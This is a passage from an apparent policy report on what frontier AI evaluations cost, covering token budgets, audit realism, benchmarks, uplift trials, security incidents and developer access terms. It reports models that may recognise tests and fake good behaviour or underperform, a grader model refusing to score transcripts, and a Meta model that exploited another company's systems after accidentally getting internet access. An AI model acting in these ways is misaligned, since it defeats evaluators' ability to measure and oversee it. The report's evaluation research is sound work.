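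The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs about twice as much as the last. Single attempts remained affordable, costing UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 an attempt, running the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in UK AISI's suite five times each would cost about $3,550 per model.

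A broader study by the institute's researchers, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), shows that bigger budgets don't help everywhere. The researchers ran six models on five public tests, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In one condition they told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other they did not. In both, the model could submit again, and any correct submission counted as a success. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the study's limit.

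| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

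The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets there. The study also reused UK AISI's hacking results for ten models, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. Extra budget seems to help most when the model can check its own work, which is easier in hacking, where it finds out at once whether a break-in worked, than in giving medical advice.

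The token budget can also change the conclusion a government draws. UK AISI tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the best models on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could do it.

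UK AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5 million cap for its published time horizons. Without it, the models passed so many tasks that the institute could not calculate a horizon. The low cap makes models comparable over time but understates what each can do, so it is better for tracking trends than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Evaluators can spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing each test's token limit among ten attempts. With ten short attempts, the share of HealthBench questions with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse. For long tasks that need tools, evaluators should probably pay for longer attempts before paying for more of them.

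Irregular suggests choosing the cap by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the cap is too low for anything to succeed, falls as the cap rises, and climbs again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point is the most economical budget for an attacker, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, since the model may solve some tasks only at higher budgets. UK AISI is working on a different rule, a "minimum informative budget", based on whether the hardest task a model can solve is still getting harder as the budget rises. It is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but nobody has yet shown that this works reliably.

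The cost may keep growing for the longest tasks. UK AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises nearly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for work lasting weeks. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, citing the institute's research paper, puts Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at The Last Ones at about $80 and ten hours. That attempt used 100 million tokens and completed 22 of the 32 steps.

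### The price of realism

An alignment audit loses much of its value once the model recognises it as a test, whereas a hacking test can still measure ability as long as the model tries. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded the cost of making audits harder to recognise.

The team started with Petri, a free auditing tool from Anthropic. One model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of any tools, while the model under test, the target, responds. An ordinary audit of up to 30 turns cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the target. The team then added a procedure called critique refinement. On every turn, the auditor drafts four possible next moves. Each draft goes through two rounds in which a copy of the target criticises it for looking like a test and the auditor rewrites it.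 The copy then compares the versions in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. This raises the number of model calls before each target response from one to 31, and the cost of a full audit to between $19 and $34.

To measure realism, the team showed the target model an audit and a genuine conversation and asked which was real. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Critique refinement raised the share of audits picked as real from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Refinement makes an audit cost roughly 20 times as much, yet Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the audit more than nine times in ten.

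The critique-refinement results cost about $160,000 in API use at list prices. Generating the audits cost $91,000, judging their realism cost $59,000, and rescoring the transcripts for bad behaviour cost an estimated $9,000 to $17,000. Trials left out of the paper cost another $32,000. A second technique, which runs the target inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, cost about $44,000 to test. Of that, $33,000 went on judging realism, because the team compared the same audits with real conversations many times. An evaluator who budgets only for running audits could therefore miss a third or more of the bill.

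A flaw in how the software reused earlier text roughly doubled the price of each refined audit of Sonnet 4.6, from $19 to $38. The team corrected for this in its cost per audit. It suggests that refining only the crucial turns might save more, but it did not try this. Anthropic supplied most of the computing, so the bill is not evidence that an outside group could have paid for the work itself.

The refined, more realistic audits found different behaviour. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 often received openly harmful requests and refused them. In the refined ones, it went along with harm hidden inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. But the refined audits also strayed from the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. When the team spent a similar amount on much longer ordinary audits, it found more alarming behaviour, but the conversations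 were less realistic. Longer audits are better for finding as many faults as possible in a model that does not adapt to tests. Realistic audits are better when the concern is that a model may be faking good behaviour. However, a model assigns the realism scores, and the team did not check them against human judgement.

### Smaller tests

Question-and-answer tests can be made much smaller and still give similar results. Hugging Face describes an analysis of Stanford's HELM that cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, replaced the 14,000 questions in the MMLU exam with 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions could have a standard error of 5 points. tinyBenchmarks does better because it uses earlier models' results to select questions that can stand in for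 many others.

A shortened test works only if a new model succeeds and fails in much the same pattern as older ones. A model that is unusually good at virology could break that pattern, and a 100-question test may have no virology questions to show it. Although a shortened test is good for placing a model in a general ranking, it is a poor way to find a specific danger.

Agent tests shrink much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Tasks that every agent passes or fails don't help rank them, and tasks that about half pass help most. The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a test about 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. When the paper tested agents whose scaffold was missing from the earlier data, the best selection method still put 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores held up much less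 well, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but 65% with a new scaffold. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four.

The tasks that the filter removes may be the most important ones for safety work, because a dangerous new ability would first appear on tasks that no earlier model could do. A filter based on the other eight models in AutoformBench would have dropped all 66 theorems that only GPT-6 Astra proved. The paper recommends full runs after a major advance in capabilities, but an evaluator may not know that one has happened until somebody pays for a full run.

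Evaluators can keep the hard tasks but save money by giving them only to models that a cheap screen selects. Flash-HELM, a version of the Stanford tests, runs every model on a small sample and spends more only on those that rank near the top. UK AISI's tiers of testing save money in the same way. But a screen can wrongly clear a model, and one that used fewer than 30 million tokens would have cleared every model on The Last Ones. Counting partial progress makes the screen more sensitive. UK AISI reports that the average number of steps completed on that network at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, so a cheap run could show that models were getting closer to full success.

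Automated graders save the most labour. Grading the version of PaperBench that checks only the code costs $10 per paper. But graders can fail on the most dangerous subjects. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate how the auditor had behaved in 893 transcripts, it refused to rate 126, mostly about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nine. A team that dropped the refused transcripts would lose much of its evidence on those subjects.

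Small grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 of 10,000 conversations and the grader is wrong 1% of the time. The grader will flag about 100 harmless conversations along with the 10 dangerous ones. People then have to read about 110 flagged transcripts, which still costs far less than reading all 10,000.

Even with these methods, evaluators still need many attempts when a failure is rare and severe. If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean result on all 149 scenarios in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main comparison would rule out only failure rates above about 2%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean audits. For Sonnet 4.6, these would cost roughly $2,800 with ordinary audits and $58,000 with refined ones, excluding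 grading. An evaluator could run ordinary audits widely and use refined ones only for suspicious cases, but a model that behaved well because it recognised the ordinary audits would never receive a refined one.

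## Test material, expert staff and security

Even if tokens were free, an evaluator would still need useful test tasks, people to establish how hard those tasks are, and secure storage for the tasks. Most of this is skilled human work, so its cost depends on wages rather than the price of computing.

### Building a task and keeping it usable

An expert writes the task and a way to score it. Someone else then has to solve it, because failing an impossible or unclear task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The evaluator also has to look for shortcuts that would let a model pass without that ability. New models often find shortcuts that people missed, so the evaluator has to keep checking for as long as the test is in use.

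METR revised the software tasks behind its time-horizon measurements in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and updated 53. It dropped or changed 40% of the old tasks, usually because they had confusing descriptions, contained scoring errors or let models cheat. The larger set gave more precise results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the new set as "nearly saturated".

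Many other tests are also saturated. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study evaluation methods, examined 60 text benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

The sooner a test stops being informative, the more it costs per model tested. METR (2026) puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, at $2.9 million, and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. If LAB-Bench were informative for only ten models, its construction would add $290,000 to the cost of testing each one. Developers once used such tests to help rule out danger, because models scored lower than experts. That argument failed for virology in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

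Checking the questions costs less than writing them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question. At that pace, three experts answering 300 questions each would need 225 to 450 hours in total. If they were paid $100 an hour, this would cost $22,500 to $45,000, and more if each question needed its own specialist.

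Questions also have to stay secret. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from LAB-Bench and another public test, Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

### The benchmark ceiling

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic model of why useful questions become scarce and expensive. Their paper, which the expert-hiring company micro1 published in July 2026, starts from the fact that nobody can observe an AI system's true quality, q, directly. People see only a score, s:

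s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, for example from leaked questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions separate the best models. The variance of the noise term is proportional to 1/B², so halving B quadruples the variance.

Validity is a weighted sum over all the questions:

B = Σ ωⱼ × φ(θⱼ − c) × (1 − zⱼ)

Each question j has a weight ωⱼ, a difficulty θⱼ and an exposure zⱼ, which runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that has leaked completely or that developers have fully optimised for. The function φ is highest when θⱼ matches c, the ability of the best models, because a question that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them. As models improve, the easier questions stop being useful, and only a shrinking group of hard ones can still tell models apart.

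Replacing test questions gets more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. A useful new question must be about as hard as the best models can manage, so each equal step in ability raises the cost by more than the last. They reason that writing a hard question takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement about cases that no rulebook covers, and a sense of how AI models fail. Few people have all of these, and hiring many writers with less expertise mostly produces more easy and medium questions.

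Private producers build too few good benchmarks because they bear the full cost but share the benefit with regulators, customers and other researchers. A producer that captures a fraction α of the benefit stops spending when α times the extra benefit equals the extra cost. If α is one-fifth, it would stop when the next dollar could still bring society $5 of benefit. Developers who fund benchmarks also have an incentive to favour the subjects in which their own models do well.

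Esposito and Zhang assume the rising cost rather than derive it from their model, and this is the weakest step. They support it with pay records for more than 1,000 professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This shows that harder work paid better at the time, but not that the price rises as models improve. Esposito is also chief economist of micro1, which sells this kind of labour.

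Some hard tests don't need highly skilled question-writers. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, a model has to recreate a complex existing program without seeing its source code, so the original programmers have already done most of the difficult work. Epoch AI also suggests submitting AI work to contests and journals where people already judge one another's work. But there are no public contests for producing dangerous viruses, so tests for biological weapons probably depend more on skilled question-writers than software tests do.

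Tasks that every model fails are still useful in a safety test. They can be evidence that no model has reached a dangerous level of ability, provided people have shown the tasks can be solved. Evaluators can therefore write some very hard tasks in advance and use them for years, if they can keep them secret. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the live questions while publishing how the evaluator chose the question writers, checked for leaks and decided when to retire a question.

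### Timing people on the same tasks

A human baseline makes a model's score meaningful outside the test. Knowing that a model completes tasks that take a professional four hours is more useful to a government than knowing that it passed 60% of a test. METR's main set of baselines, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), includes more than 800 attempts and took 2,529 hours. People spent nearly all of those hours on 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only 286 of these attempts succeeded. METR generally uses successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes, so it paid for almost nine hours of work for each usable result.

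METR recruits its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. Testers need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years' experience, and they must pass a qualifying task. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for being the fastest. If METR paid for all 2,529 hours on this scale, the total would range from $126,000 at the lowest pay with no bonuses to $632,000 at the highest pay and bonuses. Neither figure includes the cost of recruiting, supervising or checking.

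The cost grows with the length of the task, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents can now complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. One attempt at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost $8,350 to $41,750 at METR's rates. If half the attempts failed, timing one successful attempt at each of 30 such tasks would take about 60 attempts and cost $0.5 million to $2.5 million.

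In January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Cost may be one reason. Estimating saves a lot of money, but it leaves the measurements least certain for the strongest models, whose results depend most on the long tasks.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR tested fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor a month might take an insider a few days. An evaluator needs to pay for the kind of expert that the comparison calls for, because even a precise time from the wrong group can mislead.

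### What an uplift study costs

The largest published laboratory trial of AI help for novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Half of its 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, were randomly given access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had only the internet. Both groups worked through tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

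In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial, which METR says cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The trial also took a team of four people more than a year. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their pay would have been about $570,000, or 30% of the total cost.

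Even at that price, the trial was too small. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few people finishing, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the first factor is about 8.6. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, which gives about 440 people per group, or 880 in total. If each extra person cost only the assumed wages, such a trial would cost about $4.6 million. At the full average cost per participant, it would be about $11 million. The true figure probably lies between them,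 because METR says that most of the costs are fixed but a larger trial would need more laboratory space and materials.

Recording partial progress is a cheaper way to learn more. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit that counting only finished workflows would have missed.

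A study done entirely on computers is easier to run than a laboratory trial, but it can give a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both studies used models from 2025. Their results can both be right, because answering questions about cells is a different task from keeping them alive. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An evaluator who paid only for the computer study would have had good reason to be alarmed, but no evidence about how much the physical work still holds novices back.

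Laboratory trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. The METR researcher proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests used for each release. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. The researcher argues that finding capable staff, especially people who can manage such a complicated operation, is a bigger obstacle than money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, also says that these studies are hard to do well and can take months.

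Finding people willing to work without AI is also getting harder. METR (2026) ran a trial with 57 experienced software developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study. If the tasks averaged two hours, the developers' pay came to about $80,000, compared with $240,000 at the old rate.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI speeds up work. It attributes this mainly to the developers' reluctance to work without AI, but thinks the lower pay also contributed. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay.

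### Why a hard hacking test has a minimum price

Axios reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Buying ten for a test would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the computing setup.

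Such a test would be hard to reuse. Once the evaluator reports a flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the published details may end up in the training data of later models. Not reporting it would leave everyone who uses the software exposed. Testing a closed model through its developer's API could also reveal the flaw to the developer. The evaluator might therefore have to spread the cost of each zero-day over only a few models.

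The price is one executive's estimate, and it applies only to tests that need unknown flaws in real software. An evaluator can instead plant flaws in its own programs or build a simulated network. Timing one expert on a network that takes 20 hours to complete, such as UK AISI's The Last Ones, would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at METR's rates. Simulated networks also become less useful as tests when models improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on one lifelike practice attack. The leading public models could barely begin it at first, but 18 months later they could get through over half of it.

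Planted flaws also don't fully test whether a model can find flaws that years of professional scrutiny have missed. That ability is more dangerous than finding a flaw an evaluator put there, and probably harder. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, which would avoid the purchase price but put other people's systems at risk. Accidents already happen when nobody intends the model to go online. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's account of a test in which a configuration error by the outside tester, Irregular, gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Searching copies of software on isolated machines would be safer, and if models become good at it, the price of a zero-day for testing may fall.

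### Competing for the same people

Evaluators and developers often need the same experts. Micro1 supplies professionals to both train and test models, so an evaluator looking for a virologist or a lawyer may be bidding against a company that wants one to improve its next model. Esposito and Zhang found premiums of 35% to 50% over normal pay for the quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials. An evaluator who pays the normal rate for a field will probably struggle to hire them.

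Permanent staff move between evaluators and AI companies in both directions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announces the hiring of a senior economist who had been a data scientist at OpenAI. One of Kwa's co-authors worked on their paper while at METR and later joined Anthropic. These moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator may train someone for years and then lose them to a company it tests.

METR's hourly rates give a rough idea of what a skilled technical employee costs. Over a 2,000-hour year, $50 to $100 an hour comes to $100,000 to $200,000, and the highest rate with full bonuses would be $500,000. The rates are for short contracts, not salaried jobs, and don't include benefits or managers' time. A developer can also offer shares in a fast-growing company, which a nonprofit cannot match.

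Even fewer evaluators can test models on chemical, biological and nuclear topics. Much of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so evaluators need people with security clearances to write realistic questions and judge the answers. They also need approved rooms and computers, and they may be unable to publish what they find. A private evaluator without cleared staff or approved facilities has to work with a government body that has them.

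Unclassified work on dangerous subjects also needs extra staff time. Hong and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval, a laboratory with the right biosafety level, and safety training for every participant. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication.

### What an evaluator has to protect

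An evaluator may hold access keys for unreleased models, versions of models without safeguards, developers' confidential plans, and its own secret tests. METR sorts this material into four levels. The lowest two cover published data and work with public models. The third covers private models, models without their usual safeguards, and reasoning that developers hide from customers. The fourth covers the most sensitive secrets, such as training methods, release dates, and incidents inside companies. METR keeps strict barriers around the top two levels and tries not to slow down researchers who work only with the lower two. It also has a confidentiality policy with six levels, which covers matters such as its funding and its relationships with developers (METR, 2026).

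METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from an AI agent run by a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. The researcher was running several agents on a personal cloud server and had used AI to write the web app that controlled them. A bug in the app silently disabled its login. The attacker found the page, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

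The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose $600,000 in cash, but that amount would have paid for 15 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 set of tests. The thief used nearly $29,000 of credits a day, which most organisations would notice. METR did not, because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce error messages about usage limits. Because the credits were free, nobody was paying a bill that would have revealed the theft, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on that key.

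A second group of attackers spent part of May probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into giving them access. While it investigated, METR suspended nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. An outside researcher also told METR that a bug in a public website could have exposed unpublished results, including some outputs from sensitive models that METR had put in the wrong database. METR paid the researcher a reward and found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug.

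METR has since hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside security firm and moved its public websites onto separate systems. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. A September job advertisement says that security at METR is becoming a separate team. At an assumed $150,000 to $250,000 each, two security employees would cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year, not counting consultants and software. An evaluator needs much the same protection whether it tests two unreleased models a year or twenty, so this cost takes up a larger share of a small organisation's budget.

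Companies that make evaluation software are also targets. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October intrusion at Comet, which makes a platform for testing AI applications. The intruder used a key from an inactive account to reach internal test workspaces and obtained 29 keys. An evaluator that uses an outside platform may spend less on engineers, but it has to trust that platform with its access to models.

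The most damaging failure would be a leak of a developer's confidential information, which, unlike a theft of credits, the evaluator could not make good. Other developers might also withdraw their models, and the evaluator could then use its staff and tests only on public models.

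## How the terms of access change the cost

A developer's terms of access can make the same question cheap, expensive or impossible to answer. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network. If the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, the evaluator can run the tasks and count the successes. If the evaluator has only the public product, specialists must first find a way past its safeguards, and a low score may mean only that they didn't find one. If the model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, an evaluator who can only send it prompts may never discover the ability.

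### What a developer can grant

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has.

With black-box access, the shallowest kind, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds partial access to the model's workings. It can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each possible next token, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator has full access to the model and can read and change its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works)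 and use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.

Deeper access can reduce the number of runs an evaluator has to pay for. On a multiple-choice question that the model answers in one token, the log-probabilities give its chance of choosing each answer, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask repeatedly. In Miller's example of 100 questions, using log-probabilities would cut the standard error from 5 points to 2.9 with one query per question. They don't help much with long agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

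Other questions need deeper access, whatever the budget. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". An evaluator can test a model's refusals with black-box access, but can look for a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) more effectively with gradients. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which altering the internal state exposed harmful behaviour that prompts had missed.

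Evaluators also save money when they have information about the model's training data and safeguards, the set-up in which it will run, and the developer's own test results. An evaluator who knows which weaknesses the developer has already found doesn't pay specialists to find them again. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, can show whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was following an instruction.

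Developers can disclose a little or a lot on each subject. For internal test results, for example, they can give anything from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The assurance cost both sides almost nothing, but METR could not check it.

With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun what failed. A longer window requires more supervision from the developer, may delay the release and increases the evaluator's wage bill. At the $100,000 to $200,000 a year estimated earlier for a skilled technical employee, four people cost $8,000 to $16,000 for five working days and $32,000 to $64,000 for 20. Both exceed the roughly $3,550 in tokens for running UK AISI's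 capture-the-flag suite five times.

One kind of access can partly make up for another. A company that cannot give evaluators a long testing period could provide log-probabilities, so that they need fewer samples. But a large set of internal documents is of little use in a one-week test, because evaluators won't have time to read them. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor to an evaluator who cannot look inside the model.

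### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels. They describe the burdens on each side but don't estimate their cost, so the last two columns list what each side would probably have to supply.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Questions it opens | Evaluator supplies | Developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, control over safety filters, basic documents, at least 20 working days | Does the model show a dangerous ability? Do the safeguards have obvious gaps? | Tokens, about a month of staff time, security for unreleased models | A private endpoint and a contact person |
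| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses and a detailed account of internal tests | What could a determined attacker get out of the model? Where exactly do the safeguards fail? | Training examples and machine-learning engineers | Unfiltered fine-tuning and closer control of sensitive findings |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, full access to filters, details of training data, internal reports and more than 20 working days | Is the model hiding an ability? Do the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence? | Specialists in model internals, more time and stricter security | A secure environment, engineering support and a higher risk of leaks |

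Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They argue that developers could offer AL2 now. Companies have already allowed fine-tuning, access to log-probabilities and changes to sampling settings, though on separate occasions. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

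### What evaluators get in practice

Many evaluations fall short even of AL1, mainly because evaluators have too little time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 working days. Some testers told Axios in 2026 that their testing time had shrunk from weeks to days. Testers often share one endpoint (a connection to the unreleased model), with a limit on how much each can use it.

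Few organisations get access to unreleased models. UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. Access has widened since September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI had promised earlier testing but had not yet named a partner or set access terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with assessors including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

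AI developers still provide this access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He attributes short access windows and limited endpoints to that dependence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to publish what kind of access they had, which would at least help readers judge whether a reassuring result came from a rushed evaluation.

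### When money can't buy more runs

A short window and a rate limit together set a ceiling on the number of rollouts:

rollouts = tokens allowed per minute × minutes of running/tokens per rollout

Axios gives no figures for the limits, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. Four evaluators equally share an endpoint that accepts 2 million tokens a minute, so each can use 500,000. They have the model from Monday to Friday. They spend the first day connecting the scaffold and the last day checking the results, which leaves three days to run rollouts day and night. In those 4,320 minutes, each evaluator can use 2.16 billion tokens. A window of 20 working days spans 26 days with weekends. With the same two days set aside, each evaluator has 24 days for rollouts and can use 17.28 billion tokens.

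| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts in 5 working days | Rollouts in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 115,000 (average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard) | About 18,800 | About 150,000 |
| 2.5 million (UK AISI's cap for published time horizons) | 864 | 6,912 |
| 50 million (UK AISI's higher cap) | 43 | 345 |
| 100 million (the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at The Last Ones) | 21 | 172 |

The limit barely affects short tasks, but it rules out a thorough test of long ones. Running UK AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each takes 355 rollouts. If every rollout used the full 50 million tokens, the evaluator could not get through all 71 tasks once in the five-day window, but could nearly finish all five rounds in the longer one. The longer window allows eight times as many rollouts, rather than four, because preparation and checking take two days in both windows.

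Each attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, would cost about $80, so the 21 possible attempts would cost about $1,700. Even an evaluator with $1 million could not buy more attempts. If all 21 failed, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The number of rollouts an evaluator can run depends heavily on what counts towards the limit, and would be much higher if cached input were excluded. If cached input counts, the evaluator has to drop tasks, repeat them less often or stop each attempt sooner, and stopping sooner can hide abilities that appear only with large budgets. Only the developer can raise the limit, and doing so would probably use some of its computing capacity just before a launch, when its own staff also need the model.

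### Why developers hold back

Developers mainly fear theft. A rival could copy a model's weights or train an imitation on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. Log-probabilities can also reveal the size of some of a model's internal parts. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

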